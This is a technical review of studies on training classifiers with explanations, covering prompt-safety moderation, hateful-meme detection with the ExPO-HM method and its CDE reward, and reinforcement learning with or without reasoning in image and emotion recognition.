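General knowledge is enough to answer most commonsense questions. Mistral had probably learned that bodybuilders tend to be stronger than nerds, and its explanation passed that fact on to a smaller student model that may not have learned it. GPT-5.4 could not determine from a sparse health record who would develop dementia, so it could only give reasons that supported the outcome in its prompt. If the prompt had given the opposite outcome, GPT-5.4 could often have written an equally plausible explanation of the same record.

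Some of the commonsense explanations also gave the answer before the reasons. Wadhwa and colleagues print one that begins "The answer is B because". A student that learns this pattern chooses its answer in the opening words and repeats it at the end, much as if it had been trained to give the label first. Su and colleagues told GPT-5.4 not to state the label, so their students had to write the whole argument before the label.

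Wadhwa and colleagues also reported accuracy rather than ROC-AUC. A single explanation can lower ROC-AUC by pushing the scores of uncertain cases to the extremes. This could explain why explanation-first training lowered ROC-AUC but raised F1 for heart disease and stroke. It cannot fully explain the drop for dementia, where the best explanation-first model also made more errors at its default threshold.

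### A reason after the verdict in prompt-safety classification

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) studied content moderation, which neither of the studies above covered. They trained a model with 400 million parameters to label a user's prompt "safe" or "unsafe" and then give a reason. The larger Ministral 3 8B wrote a one-sentence reason for each of the 29,095 training prompts after seeing the human annotators' label. For example, it wrote that a user asking about local traffic wanted neutral information to plan a journey. The smaller model always wrote its label before its reason, so the reason could affect the label only through training.

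The researchers used two training methods. Full fine-tuning updated all 396 million of the model's parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) left them unchanged and trained about 8 million added weights. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of recall on safe prompts and recall on unsafe prompts.

With LoRA, adding reasons to the verdicts raised balanced accuracy by 4.0 points, from 78.7% to 82.7% (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.4 points). With full fine-tuning, it rose by 1.3 points, from 81.3% to 82.6%, which could be due to chance. These are averages over 15 runs for verdicts alone and nine for verdicts with reasons.

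Part of the LoRA gain may come from a poor learning rate for the model without reasons. When the researchers halved that rate, the model's accuracy rose to 80.4%, which cuts the gain to 2.3 points. They did not retrain the model with reasons at the lower rate, so its best result is unknown.

The reasons made a larger difference on unfamiliar data. ToxicChat contains real user requests, while the prompts in WildJailbreak are synthetic, and many are disguised attempts to get harmful answers. OR-Bench measures over-refusal, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that a classifier wrongly flags. The last column shows results for Ministral 3 8B, which received instructions but no training on the task.

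| Test | LoRA, verdict only | LoRA, verdict and reason | Full fine-tuning, verdict only | Full fine-tuning, verdict and reason | Prompted 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, familiar data | 78.7% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 82.6% | 76.8% |
| Balanced accuracy, WildJailbreak | 55.7% | 69.0% | 57.7% | 68.7% | 77.7% |
| Balanced accuracy, ToxicChat | 76.8% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 86.3% | 80.2% |
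| Harmless prompts flagged, OR-Bench | 66.0% | 29.1% | 45.7% | 34.2% | 2.6% |
| Toxic prompts caught, OR-Bench | 81.8% | 88.4% | 73.9% | 93.0% | 94.7% |

With LoRA, the reasons cut over-refusal by more than half while the model caught more toxic prompts, so the improvement did not come from flagging less. Over-refusal had a standard deviation between runs of about 13 to 18 points in these four versions. The reduction under LoRA was still large enough to be reliable, but the reduction under full fine-tuning was not. Even with reasons, the small models flagged more than ten times as many harmless prompts as the 8B model, so accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to how such a classifier would perform with ordinary users.

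Alderete and colleagues then retrained the LoRA model with substitutes for the reasons, to see which part of them mattered:

- A fixed sentence of average length, identical after every verdict, gave 78.2%, no better than the verdict alone.
- Reasons borrowed from other prompts, whatever their label, gave 80.3%, or 42% of the original gain.
- Reasons borrowed from other prompts with the same label gave 81.1%, or 60% of the gain.

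Reasons borrowed from other prompts also reduced over-refusal, to 44.3% when their labels could differ from the prompt's and 40.7% when they matched. So neither the target's extra length nor agreement between the reason and the verdict explains the improvement. About 40% of the gain depended on the reason being about the prompt itself. These percentages are imprecise because the runs with borrowed reasons used a later version of the software, and a difference of less than half a point between versions would be enough to change how the researchers classified each result.

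### How random words can improve a classifier

Random words have improved some classifiers, although a fixed sentence did not help the prompt-safety model. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train Mistral-7B to rate conversations from 1 to 5 for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. They tested each quality on six datasets, and training with explanations beat training on ratings alone in all 18 cases. They describe the training targets as label-explanation pairs and measured error only on the rating, so the rating probably came first.

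Three language models rated each conversation and explained their ratings under four different prompts. The researchers averaged the 12 ratings and merged the 12 explanations into one. A merged explanation can contain details that an average rating leaves out, which may account for some of its value.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations of naturalness with random words. Across seven test sets, the average squared error was 0.0179 with ratings alone and 0.0124 with real explanations. Random dictionary words gave 0.0168, but were no better than ratings alone on three of the test sets. Words drawn at random from the real explanations gave 0.0154, or 0.0150 when they came only from explanations of conversations with the same rating.

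The next table shows how much of the improvement over labels alone each substitute preserved in the three studies. The shares for Wadhwa and colleagues and for Shah and colleagues are calculated from their published scores. The studies used different tasks and measures, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Text after the label | Study | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| The input's own explanation, words shuffled | Wadhwa and colleagues | 86% |
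| Another input's explanation, same label | Alderete and colleagues | 60% |
| Random words from explanations with the same rating | Shah and colleagues | 53% |
| Random words from all explanations | Shah and colleagues | 45% |
| Another input's explanation, any label | Alderete and colleagues | 42% |
| Random dictionary words | Shah and colleagues | 21% |
| Words close in meaning to the answer | Wadhwa and colleagues | About 0% |
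| The same sentence every time | Alderete and colleagues | None |

The studies agree more closely than their main results suggest. Explanations taken from other examples and random words taken from real explanations preserve similar shares of the accuracy gain, and both work slightly better when they come from examples with the same label.

Random words and a fixed sentence probably differ mainly in predictability. The prompt-safety model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred training steps. After that, the sentence added almost nothing to the loss and so had almost no effect on the model's weights. Borrowed reasons stayed hard to predict, with high loss until the end of training. Words close in meaning to the answer may have failed for the same reason as the fixed sentence, since the answer determines them.

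However, unpredictable text alone helps little, as the result for dictionary words shows. Vocabulary from real explanations helps more, perhaps because it teaches the model which concepts matter for the task. Words about the particular input help most, and their order hardly matters.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words act as regularisation, making it harder for the model to memorise its training examples. Their models trained on ratings alone often began to get worse on test data after one pass through the training set, while models trained with explanations remained stable. But explanations already helped after a single pass, when the errors quoted above were measured. The prompt-safety models also made only one pass, and their accuracy was still rising at the end. Preventing later overfitting therefore cannot be the only benefit.

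Reasons may also focus training on difficult examples, a mechanism that Alderete and colleagues describe but did not test. If the model would have chosen the wrong label, it also assigns higher probability to reasons for that label, so the correct reason produces a larger loss. This might explain why a prompt's own reason works better than one borrowed from another prompt.

None of this supports putting random words before a label. A model trained that way would have to generate random words when it is used and then base its label on them. The results of Wadhwa and colleagues with shuffled explanations show that such a model can perform badly.

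Training on explanations can make a model's labels more accurate even if the explanations it learns to write are useless. The prompt-safety model trained on reasons borrowed from other prompts with the same label wrote one distinct reason for every 23 prompts. The model trained on reasons borrowed regardless of label wrote one for every 100, and usually gave the same reason for both "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. Both models still classified prompts more accurately than the one trained on verdicts alone.

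## ExPO-HM: training a hateful-meme detector to explain first

ExPO-HM (Explain-then-Detect Policy Optimization for Hateful Memes) is a method for training vision-language models to explain a meme before labelling it. Mei and colleagues designed it after finding that explanation-first models trained with standard methods performed worse than models trained to label directly.

### The deficit on three datasets

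The researchers used three datasets, each with a test set split roughly evenly between hateful and benign memes. Facebook's Hateful Memes has 1,000 test memes, as does MAMI, a collection of misogynistic and harmless memes. PrideMM, which covers LGBTQ+ themes, has 507. The table gives macro F1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. DPO is a training method that learns from pairs of outputs.

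| Training | Order | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Direct labelling | 59.8 | 63.4 | 65.2 |
| None | Explanation-first | 65.9 | 63.9 | 59.4 |
| SFT | Direct labelling | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| SFT | Explanation-first | 74.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| DPO | Explanation-first | 73.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 |
| GRPO | Explanation-first | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |

After training, direct labelling led the best explanation-first model by 0.5 points on Hateful Memes, 1.3 on MAMI and 2.4 on PrideMM. The gap on Hateful Memes was much wider with the 3-billion-parameter model, where direct labelling scored 71.9 and GRPO scored 63.4. Before training, the larger model had done better on Hateful Memes when it explained first. Direct labelling moved ahead because fine-tuning raised its score by 15.2 points, compared with 8.6 for explaining first.

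The researchers trained the explanation-first SFT model only on labels, then prompted it to explain before answering. They also trained a model on its own explanations that had reached the correct label, but it did worse. The model had written those explanations itself, without seeing the label, so a mismatch between a teacher's explanations and a student's cannot be the cause.

Two earlier explanation-first systems use prompting alone. LOREHM, from *Towards Low-Resource Harmful Meme Detection with LMM Agents* (2024), makes a preliminary assessment of a meme, then classifies it using a stored set of insights. With a 34-billion-parameter model, it scored 65.6 on Hateful Memes and 75.3 on MAMI.

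*Read as You See* (Pan, Quan and colleagues, 2025) presents the other system, U-CoT+. A small vision-language model answers separate questions about the people in a meme, such as their race, gender and any disability. The questions are necessary because models trained for safety often describe people only as "a person". A text-only model merges the answers into a description, then applies human-written guidelines to it step by step. U-CoT+ scored 72.4 on Hateful Memes, 79.9 on MAMI and 71.4 on PrideMM. It beat the fine-tuned direct labeller on MAMI, although nobody had trained it on that dataset. Because these systems differ from the direct labeller in so many ways, their scores are weak evidence about the effect of explaining first.

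### How DPO and GRPO train an explanation

DPO (direct preference optimisation) needs a preferred and a rejected output for the same input. Mei and colleagues had the model explain and label each meme several times. They treated an output with the correct label as preferred (y⁺) and one with the wrong label as rejected (y⁻). For a meme *x*, the loss is

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

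Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an output, π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy from before training assigns to it, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β sets how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to 1.39, and with β = 0.5 the loss falls to 0.41. The researchers tried five values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best.

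GRPO needs no pairs, because it compares each output with the rest of its group. An output *g* with reward r_g has the advantage

A_g = (r_g − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the earlier example, where one of four outputs has the correct label, that output has an advantage of +1.73, so training raises its probability. The wrong outputs each have an advantage of −0.58, so training lowers theirs. Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. Once an output's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no benefit. A separate penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

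Both methods treat the explanation and the label as one output, so an explanation gets credit whenever the label after it is correct. With GRPO, if all the outputs for a meme get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that meme.

### Missed targets and a weak reward

Mei and colleagues give two reasons for the deficit. First, explanations often fail to identify the group under attack or the rule that a meme breaks, and so lead to the wrong label. Second, a reward for a correct yes or no is too weak a signal to teach a model how to reason about memes. They compare this to training human moderators with only yes/no answers, whereas real moderators learn from a detailed manual.

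The GRPO model missed the target of one meme that shows a woman's body with a caption about a "sandwich maker" that doubles as an ironing board. It explained the meme as a joke about a kitchen appliance and answered "benign". The researchers print nine hateful memes that this model labelled benign, and it described seven of them as humorous in its explanations. Pan and colleagues had noticed the same charitable reading in language models, and their guidelines tell the model not to assume a playful tone.

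The GRPO model also did poorly at naming the type of attack. Its F1 was 79.6 for benign memes, but between 5.4 and 36.5 for each of the seven attack types. Direct labelling was only slightly better, with a micro F1 (which pools decisions across all categories) of 64.7 compared with 61.2 for GRPO, so both kinds of model had trouble recognising attacks. This weakness may do more damage when a model explains first, because a written misreading then influences the label.

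With two labels, a model can easily reach the correct answer through a poor explanation. GRPO then makes that explanation more likely because the answer earned a reward.

### Learning the policy before the verdict

ExPO-HM begins with supervised fine-tuning on a "policy manual". A human expert turned each dataset's annotator instructions into a short list of categories with definitions. For Hateful Memes, the manual covers seven types of attack and five kinds of protected group. "Dehumanizing", for example, means presenting a group as subhuman, explicitly or implicitly. The model receives the meme with this list and learns to output the correct categories, or "Benign" if none apply. It does not train on written explanations at this stage.

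The next stage is GRPO with explanations. In the first half of training, the model explains each meme and then names the attack type or target group. In the second half, these tasks alternate equally with the simpler question of whether the meme is hateful. The researchers tried other schedules and got similar results as long as the detailed categories came first.

Detailed categories make the reward more informative. A meme can have several correct categories, so an answer can earn partial credit, and it loses credit for naming extra ones. A model is also less likely to guess "dehumanizing" and "religion" correctly than to guess "hateful" correctly. Another part of the reward depends on whether the output follows the required format.

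Some categories have few examples. The training data contains 1,318 memes with dehumanising attacks but only 205 with slurs and 114 that call for a group's exclusion.

### Rewarding confidence with conditional decision entropy

The remaining part of ExPO-HM is a reward based on conditional decision entropy (CDE), which measures how uncertain the model is about the label once it has written its explanation. For a meme *x*, an explanation *e* and possible labels *d*, it is

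H(d | e, x) = −Σ_d p(d | e, x) · log p(d | e, x)

CDE is zero when the model gives one label a probability of 1, and it reaches its maximum for two labels, 1 bit, when the model gives each a probability of 0.5. To measure CDE for a whole model, the researchers sample 16 explanations of each meme and average the results.

CDE does not measure uncertainty about which explanation the model will write. Suppose a model explains a meme as an insult on half of its runs and as a harmless pun on the rest, and each explanation leads to the matching label with probability 1. Its CDE is zero, even though it is equally likely to label the meme hateful or harmless.

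The reward depends on whether the label is correct as well as on CDE, here written *h*.

| Label | h at most 0.1 | h between 0.1 and 0.5 | h at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | w | w · (0.5 − h) / 0.4 | 0 |
| Wrong | −ρw | w · (h − 0.1) / 0.4 | w |

With the default settings of w = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25, a confident correct answer earns a bonus of 0.2, a confident wrong answer loses 0.05, and an uncertain wrong answer earns 0.2. The next table adds this bonus to the accuracy reward, which is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and leaves out the format reward.

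| Probability the model gave its label | CDE in bits | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 1.11 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The published equations multiply by *w* twice, once when defining the bonus and again when adding it to the total, which would make the bonus a fifth as large. The table applies *w* once because the text describes it as the maximum contribution. The main definition also doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. If it uses bits, as an appendix does, the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 correspond to 98.7% and 89% confidence. If it uses natural logarithms, they correspond to about 98% and 80%.

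The bonus matters most when all the outputs for a meme have the same label. Suppose four outputs are all correct, two with 99% confidence and two with 60%. With the accuracy reward alone, every advantage is zero. With the bonus, the rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The training signal is therefore strong even though the bonus is small, and it would be equally strong with *w* applied twice. If all four outputs are wrong, the less confident ones get the higher reward.

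### Results on labels and categories

The best direct system that Mei and colleagues compared with ExPO-HM is RA-HMD, by an overlapping group of researchers. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first presented it as LMM-RGCL. RA-HMD fine-tunes a vision-language model to output the label and, at the same time, trains a small classifier on the model's internal representation of the meme.

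In a second stage, RA-HMD freezes the language model and continues to train the classifier. For each meme, it finds two similar memes, one with the same label and one with the opposite label. Training moves the meme's representation closer to the first and away from the second. This suits Facebook's dataset, which pairs many hateful memes with harmless versions.

The table compares macro F1 for the hateful-or-benign decision and micro F1 for the detailed categories, all with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

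| Task | Direct SFT | RA-HMD | ExPO-HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes, hateful or benign | 75.0 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| MAMI, hateful or benign | 78.1 | 81.0 | 82.3 |
| PrideMM, hateful or benign | 75.6 | 77.8 | 78.7 |
| Hateful Memes, attack type | 64.7 | Not tested | 75.6 |
| Hateful Memes, target group | 71.1 | Not tested | 77.2 |
| MAMI, attack type | 63.1 | Not tested | 73.0 |
| PrideMM, stance | 60.2 | Not tested | 68.4 |
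| PrideMM, target | 61.0 | Not tested | 65.1 |

ExPO-HM had the highest score on every task. It beat direct SFT by 3.1 to 6.1 points on the two-way decision and by 4.1 to 10.9 points on the detailed categories. The theory of chain of thought as decomposition predicts a larger benefit when there are more categories. But ExPO-HM was also trained on definitions of those categories, which the direct SFT model did not receive, so the definitions could explain the difference.

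The 3-billion-parameter model also scored higher with ExPO-HM than with direct SFT, by 2.8 points on Hateful Memes and MAMI and by 1.3 on PrideMM. On Hateful Memes, it scored 11.3 points higher with ExPO-HM than with GRPO.

Both versions of the larger model still missed memes that require several inferences or outside knowledge to understand. One such meme refers to the September 11 attacks to argue against immigration. ExPO-HM described its caption as a factual statement about the attacks and labelled the meme benign.

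### Contributions of the manual, the curriculum and CDE

To separate the effects, the researchers added the three components one at a time to ordinary GRPO on Hateful Memes.

| Training | Hateful or benign, F1 | Attack type, F1 | Target group, F1 | Average CDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 | 0.263 |
| With policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 0.092 |
| With manual and detailed categories first | 78.4 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 0.056 |
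| With manual, detailed categories first and CDE reward | 81.1 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 0.026 |

The manual raised F1 for attack types by 9.6 points but added only 1.3 points to the two-way decision. The CDE reward added 2.7 points to the two-way decision but little more than one point to the detailed categories. The researchers added the components in only one order, so it is unclear how much the CDE reward would help without the manual.

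Most of the fall in CDE came before the researchers began rewarding low CDE. The manual and the order of tasks cut it from 0.263 to 0.056, perhaps because a model that has learned the rules is less uncertain about its decisions.

Explanations also became longer. In the two-way task, ordinary GRPO produced responses averaging 28 tokens, and putting the detailed categories first raised this to 52. That is still only a few sentences, far less than reasoning models write for mathematics problems. The researchers consider the added length a sign of more detailed reasoning, but they did not test whether the length itself improved the labels.

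The ExPO-HM paper also compares five ways of preparing the model for reinforcement learning. The table gives F1 for classifying memes as hateful or not on the Hateful Memes dataset. The model explains first in every case, and the last column shows the result with the rest of the ExPO-HM method added.

| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 73.3 |
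| "Hateful" or "benign" labels | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| Human-written explanations | 72.2 | 79.2 |
| Detailed categories | 72.5 | 78.9 |
| Detailed categories with the policy manual | 74.3 | 81.1 |

Fine-tuning on only the labels "hateful" and "benign" gave nearly the best score at first, but reinforcement learning did not improve it. On attack types and target groups, this model ended up about two points below the one that was not fine-tuned first. High accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to which model will benefit from reinforcement learning. One reason may be that a model trained only to output two labels has little to put in its explanations.

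Human-written explanations did worse than the manual, which the researchers attribute to the explanations being unlike what the model would write. They still did much better than no preparation and slightly better than detailed categories without definitions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of style, because the human-written explanations cover only about 3,000 hateful memes and no benign ones.

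### Quality of the explanations

The language model GPT-4o mini rated each explanation from 0 to 10 by how well it matched a human-written reason why the meme was hateful. The average was 5.0 for the untrained model, 5.2 for GRPO, 5.5 for RA-HMD (which can explain if prompted) and 6.2 for ExPO-HM. Four other judge models gave different scores but also rated ExPO-HM highest. GPT-5 gave lower scores, with 5.0 for ExPO-HM and 4.1 for GRPO.

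These scores partly reflect accuracy. The evaluation includes only hateful memes, so a model that answers "benign" will usually give a reason that contradicts the human one. A reworded version of the judge's instructions capped the score at 2 for any wrong "benign" answer, and the average scores hardly changed. ExPO-HM could therefore score higher just by recognising more hateful memes, without explaining them any better.

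The evaluation memes also came from the Hateful Memes validation set, which the researchers had used to choose the best version of each model and the settings of the CDE reward. Choosing versions this way could inflate every trained model's scores. Tuning the CDE settings could give ExPO-HM a further advantage over the others, though the researchers report stable results across a range of settings.

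Three annotators per example then rated explanations from GRPO and ExPO-HM, with the two models in random order. They judged that the label followed from the explanation in 96% of cases for GRPO and 100% for ExPO-HM. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, GRPO averaged 1.6 and ExPO-HM averaged 2.2. A score of 2 means that an explanation contains some relevant points but that a moderator could use it only after major edits. The annotators agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement).

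The gap between the two measures shows that an explanation can support its label perfectly and still be of limited help in understanding the meme. For example, ExPO-HM labelled the dog meme correctly, but its explanation referred to a derogatory term for men that is not in the caption.

Mei and colleagues argue that CDE can serve as a proxy for reasoning quality. Across 60 results, covering all their set-ups with three random seeds each, lower CDE correlated with higher judge scores (Pearson r = −0.78). But each result is an average for a whole model. Better training may lower CDE and improve explanations independently, so the correlation does not show that CDE can distinguish good explanations from bad ones by the same model. A model can also lower its CDE by becoming more certain of wrong answers, which makes CDE a weaker measure of quality once training rewards it.

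### Whether explaining produced the gain

ExPO-HM beats RA-HMD by 0.9 points on Hateful Memes, 1.3 on MAMI and 0.9 on PrideMM. On 1,000 memes, 0.9 points is about nine memes. If the two systems labelled 150 of them differently, chance alone would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 12 memes. The three leads together amount to about 27 memes out of 2,507, and at the same rate of disagreement the standard deviation would be about 19.

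Mei and colleagues report each F1 score as a single figure, with no spread or significance test, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs. They used three random seeds for the correlation between CDE and explanation quality, but do not give the results for each seed.

An older score for RA-HMD makes ExPO-HM's lead on Hateful Memes more doubtful. When Mei and colleagues introduced RA-HMD, they reported 82.1% accuracy using the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B. On a balanced test set, that accuracy implies a macro F1 of at least 81.5, slightly above ExPO-HM's 81.1. The comparison is valid only if both papers used the same test memes. On MAMI and PrideMM, the older version's accuracy was 79.9% and 78.1%, below ExPO-HM's F1 scores.

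A larger problem is that Mei and colleagues report no direct labeller with matching training. RA-HMD and the direct SFT model were trained without the policy manual, the order of tasks or the CDE reward. A direct labeller could learn the categories from the same manual, practise them before the two-way decision, and receive the same rewards for its labels without writing anything first. CDE would then be the entropy of the label given the meme. Without this comparison, the results do not show how much of the gain, if any, comes from explaining.

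The direct labeller could plausibly benefit, because RA-HMD shows that standard fine-tuning does not get the best accuracy from direct labelling. With Qwen2-VL-7B, RA-HMD raised accuracy on Hateful Memes from 78.6% to 82.1% without explanations or detailed categories. It trained in under four hours on one GPU, while ExPO-HM took about four hours on eight.

The results do show, more narrowly, that changing the training can reduce the deficit that explaining first produces under ordinary training, since the same model gained 6.6 points on Hateful Memes when its training changed. A service that wants explanations for its moderators can have them with accuracy close to that of the best direct system, which is useful even if explaining contributed nothing to the accuracy.

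### Sharp decisions and false alarms

The CDE reward is meant to make a model confident when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. On the Hateful Memes validation set, ExPO-HM's average CDE was 0.019 for correct answers and 0.048 for wrong ones. GRPO showed the reverse, with 0.278 for correct answers and 0.226 for wrong ones. ExPO-HM's confidence is therefore some indication of whether it is right.

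But a CDE of 0.048 corresponds to about 99% confidence. The model is therefore very confident when it makes a mistake, and its average wrong answer falls in the range that the reward penalises.

The reward itself helps to explain this. Suppose that the label a model favours is right 70% of the time, and that the model cannot tell which cases are the exceptions. If it gives the label an honest probability of 70% and samples its answer accordingly, it is right 58% of the time, and its expected reward is

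0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.2 ≈ 0.66

If it claims 99% confidence instead, it is right 69.6% of the time and its expected reward is

0.696 × 1.2 − 0.304 × 0.05 ≈ 0.82

Overconfidence earns a higher reward than honest uncertainty. An accuracy reward alone also favours overconfidence, because sampling from honest probabilities sometimes selects the less likely label, but the CDE bonus widens the difference in reward from about 0.12 to 0.16. With the default settings, overconfidence earns more whenever the favoured label is right more than about 52% of the time, despite the small penalty for confident errors.

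Mei and colleagues nevertheless found better calibration with ExPO-HM. For the larger model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.0 points, compared with 22.1 with GRPO. The Brier score, the average squared error of the model's probabilities, fell from 0.287 to 0.214 for the larger model and from 0.441 to 0.283 for the smaller one. A model that gave every meme a 50% chance of being hateful would score 0.25, so only the larger ExPO-HM model did better. Some of the improvement probably came from higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly always confident becomes better calibrated just by making fewer mistakes.

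Mei and colleagues report neither ROC-AUC nor recall at a 1% false-positive rate, so it is unclear how ExPO-HM would perform at a strict threshold. Explaining first often lowers recall at such thresholds by pushing scores to the extremes, and the CDE reward pushes them further.

An F1 of 81.1 on the balanced Hateful Memes test set means about 190 errors. If half are false alarms, the model wrongly flags about 95 of the 500 benign memes. A 1% limit on false alarms allows only five, so the threshold would have to exclude about 90 of these memes. Many of these may score near 0.99, in which case recall would depend on small differences between scores close to 1.

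The outcome could still be good if those small differences separate hateful from benign memes well, and the lower CDE of correct answers suggests they might. Averaging each meme's score over several explanations could also help, and the 16 explanations per meme that the researchers sampled to measure CDE would be enough to test this.

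## Reinforcement learning with and without a written explanation

The ExPO-HM results don't show whether explaining contributed to the gain, because Mei and colleagues did not give the same training to a model that labels directly. Researchers in image recognition have run a similar comparison by training two copies of one model on the same images with reinforcement learning and rewarding both for correct labels. One copy must write an explanation before its label (these papers call this "thinking"), and the other must give the label immediately.

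### The comparison in image classification

In *To Think or Not To Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, on 11 standard image collections. Both copies of the model trained with GRPO on four images per class, without supervised fine-tuning first, and chose their answers from a list of class names. The table shows the average accuracy and the accuracy on four of the collections.

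| Training | Average of 11 | Car models | Satellite images | Flowers | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 35.8% | 45.7% | 64.4% | 73.9% |
| SFT on labels | 70.7% | 71.1% | 75.2% | 96.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO, explanation-first | 81.3% | 80.2% | 49.5% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| GRPO, direct labelling | 84.4% | 92.5% | 58.0% | 91.6% | 86.1% |

The direct copy was more accurate than the explaining copy on nine of the eleven collections, tied on one and less accurate on one. If explaining made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time. The size of the advantage is less certain, because cars, satellite images and flowers account for three-quarters of it. On the other eight collections, the direct copy led by only about one point on average. It also did better on classes it had not trained on (81.9% compared with 79.2%). Training on ImageNet took 94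 minutes for the direct copy and 1,587 minutes for the explaining copy.

Besides the explanation, the two copies differed slightly in their rewards. The explaining copy received a second reward for following the required format, while the direct copy was rewarded only if its whole output matched the label exactly. Each result also comes from a single random seed.

Li and colleagues also trained models that could choose whether to explain. By the end of training, the 2B model answered everything directly, while the 7B model explained every mathematics problem and no visual puzzles. On one set of puzzles, this 2B model scored 75.5%, compared with 70.9% for a 2B model that had been required to answer directly throughout training. Neither wrote explanations in the test, so either some early practice at explaining helped, or two similar training runs can differ by several points.

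Asking a model to choose when to reason may not work without such training. *Think or Not?* (2025) reports that a model told to skip its reasoning on simple questions still wrote it out in full. On a phone-navigation task, 52.1% of that model's answers were right with or without reasoning, and another 14.5% were right only without it.

### Emotions and species

Removing the explanation also helped in a task with no fixed list of labels. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions of people in video clips. They first trained it on about 31,000 clips with written descriptions of the emotional cues, which served as its explanations, and then used GRPO on 1,000 clips with labels checked by people. A version that output only the emotion words in both stages scored higher.

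The answer-only version produced long lists of emotions, which can raise a model's score because the scoring method ignores synonyms. But penalties that stopped the long lists lowered its score by less than a point, from 68.4 to between 67.6 and 68.1.

Work on recognising species has adopted direct labelling without testing the alternative. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026) cites the image-classification result to justify training without explanations. Its 3-billion-parameter model had to pick an animal's species from four similar options. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 40.3% to 46.3%, and adding a technique that uses knowledge from a biology model raised it to 49.2%. Direct training therefore works on this task, but nobody knows whether the same model trained to explain first would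 have done worse.

### Testing the proposed causes

Lian and colleagues suggest that the descriptions their model started from were noisy and taught it flawed reasoning, but they did not test this with better descriptions. Noisy starting text cannot account for every case, because the image classifiers started with no written explanations and still did worse when they explained.

Another possibility is that the explanation misleads the model when it labels an example. To test this, Li and colleagues gave an empty reasoning section to copies that had been trained to explain, so that they answered directly. The table compares them with copies that answered directly throughout training.

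| Task and model size | Trained to explain, explains | Trained to explain, answers directly | Trained to answer directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial questions, 2B | 70.4% | 71.7% | 76.8% |
| Spatial questions, 7B | 80.4% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| Visual puzzles, 2B | 52.5% | 62.9% | 70.9% |
| Visual puzzles, 7B | 66.6% | 76.9% | 80.7% |
| Visual mathematics, 2B | 44.9% | 41.9% | 48.8% |
| Visual mathematics, 7B | 64.6% | 61.2% | 59.1% |

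On puzzles, suppressing the explanation closed more than half of the gap, so much of the harm came from the explanation itself. On spatial questions, it closed only a fifth of the gap for the 2B model. In image classification, suppressing the explanation made the model less accurate on every dataset it had trained on, though it often helped on new datasets. Most of the loss in image classification therefore seems to come from training.

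Explaining may also make the training harder, because GRPO rewards any explanation that comes before a correct label. On the two collections where Li and colleagues tracked progress, the copy that answered directly was well ahead within the first 30 steps. They then tested putting the explanation after the label. On four image collections, the 7B model scored 77.3% when it explained first, 80.9% when it gave the label first and 81.9% with no explanation.

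Putting the label first therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the model still did slightly worse than with direct labelling. In dementia prediction, label-first training did better than direct labelling, probably because a stronger model wrote the explanations. Under GRPO, the model writes its own explanations and is rewarded only for the label, so it doesn't learn what a good explanation contains.

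Small models may also be too weak to write useful explanations. The 2B model often wrote little more than "This is a photo of" and the class name. On the same four collections, the advantage of direct labelling shrank from 7.4 points for the 2B model to 4.6 for the 7B model. On visual mathematics, it reversed (last two rows of the table). Li and colleagues tested no models larger than 7 billion parameters, so explaining might not hurt image classification in larger models.

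### *Learn Before You Judge*: one objective at a time

ProKDA, a hateful-meme detector published after ExPO-HM, labels memes directly and beats ExPO-HM's scores on all three datasets. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining and labelling interfere with each other when a model learns both at once, so each stage of ProKDA's training has a single objective.

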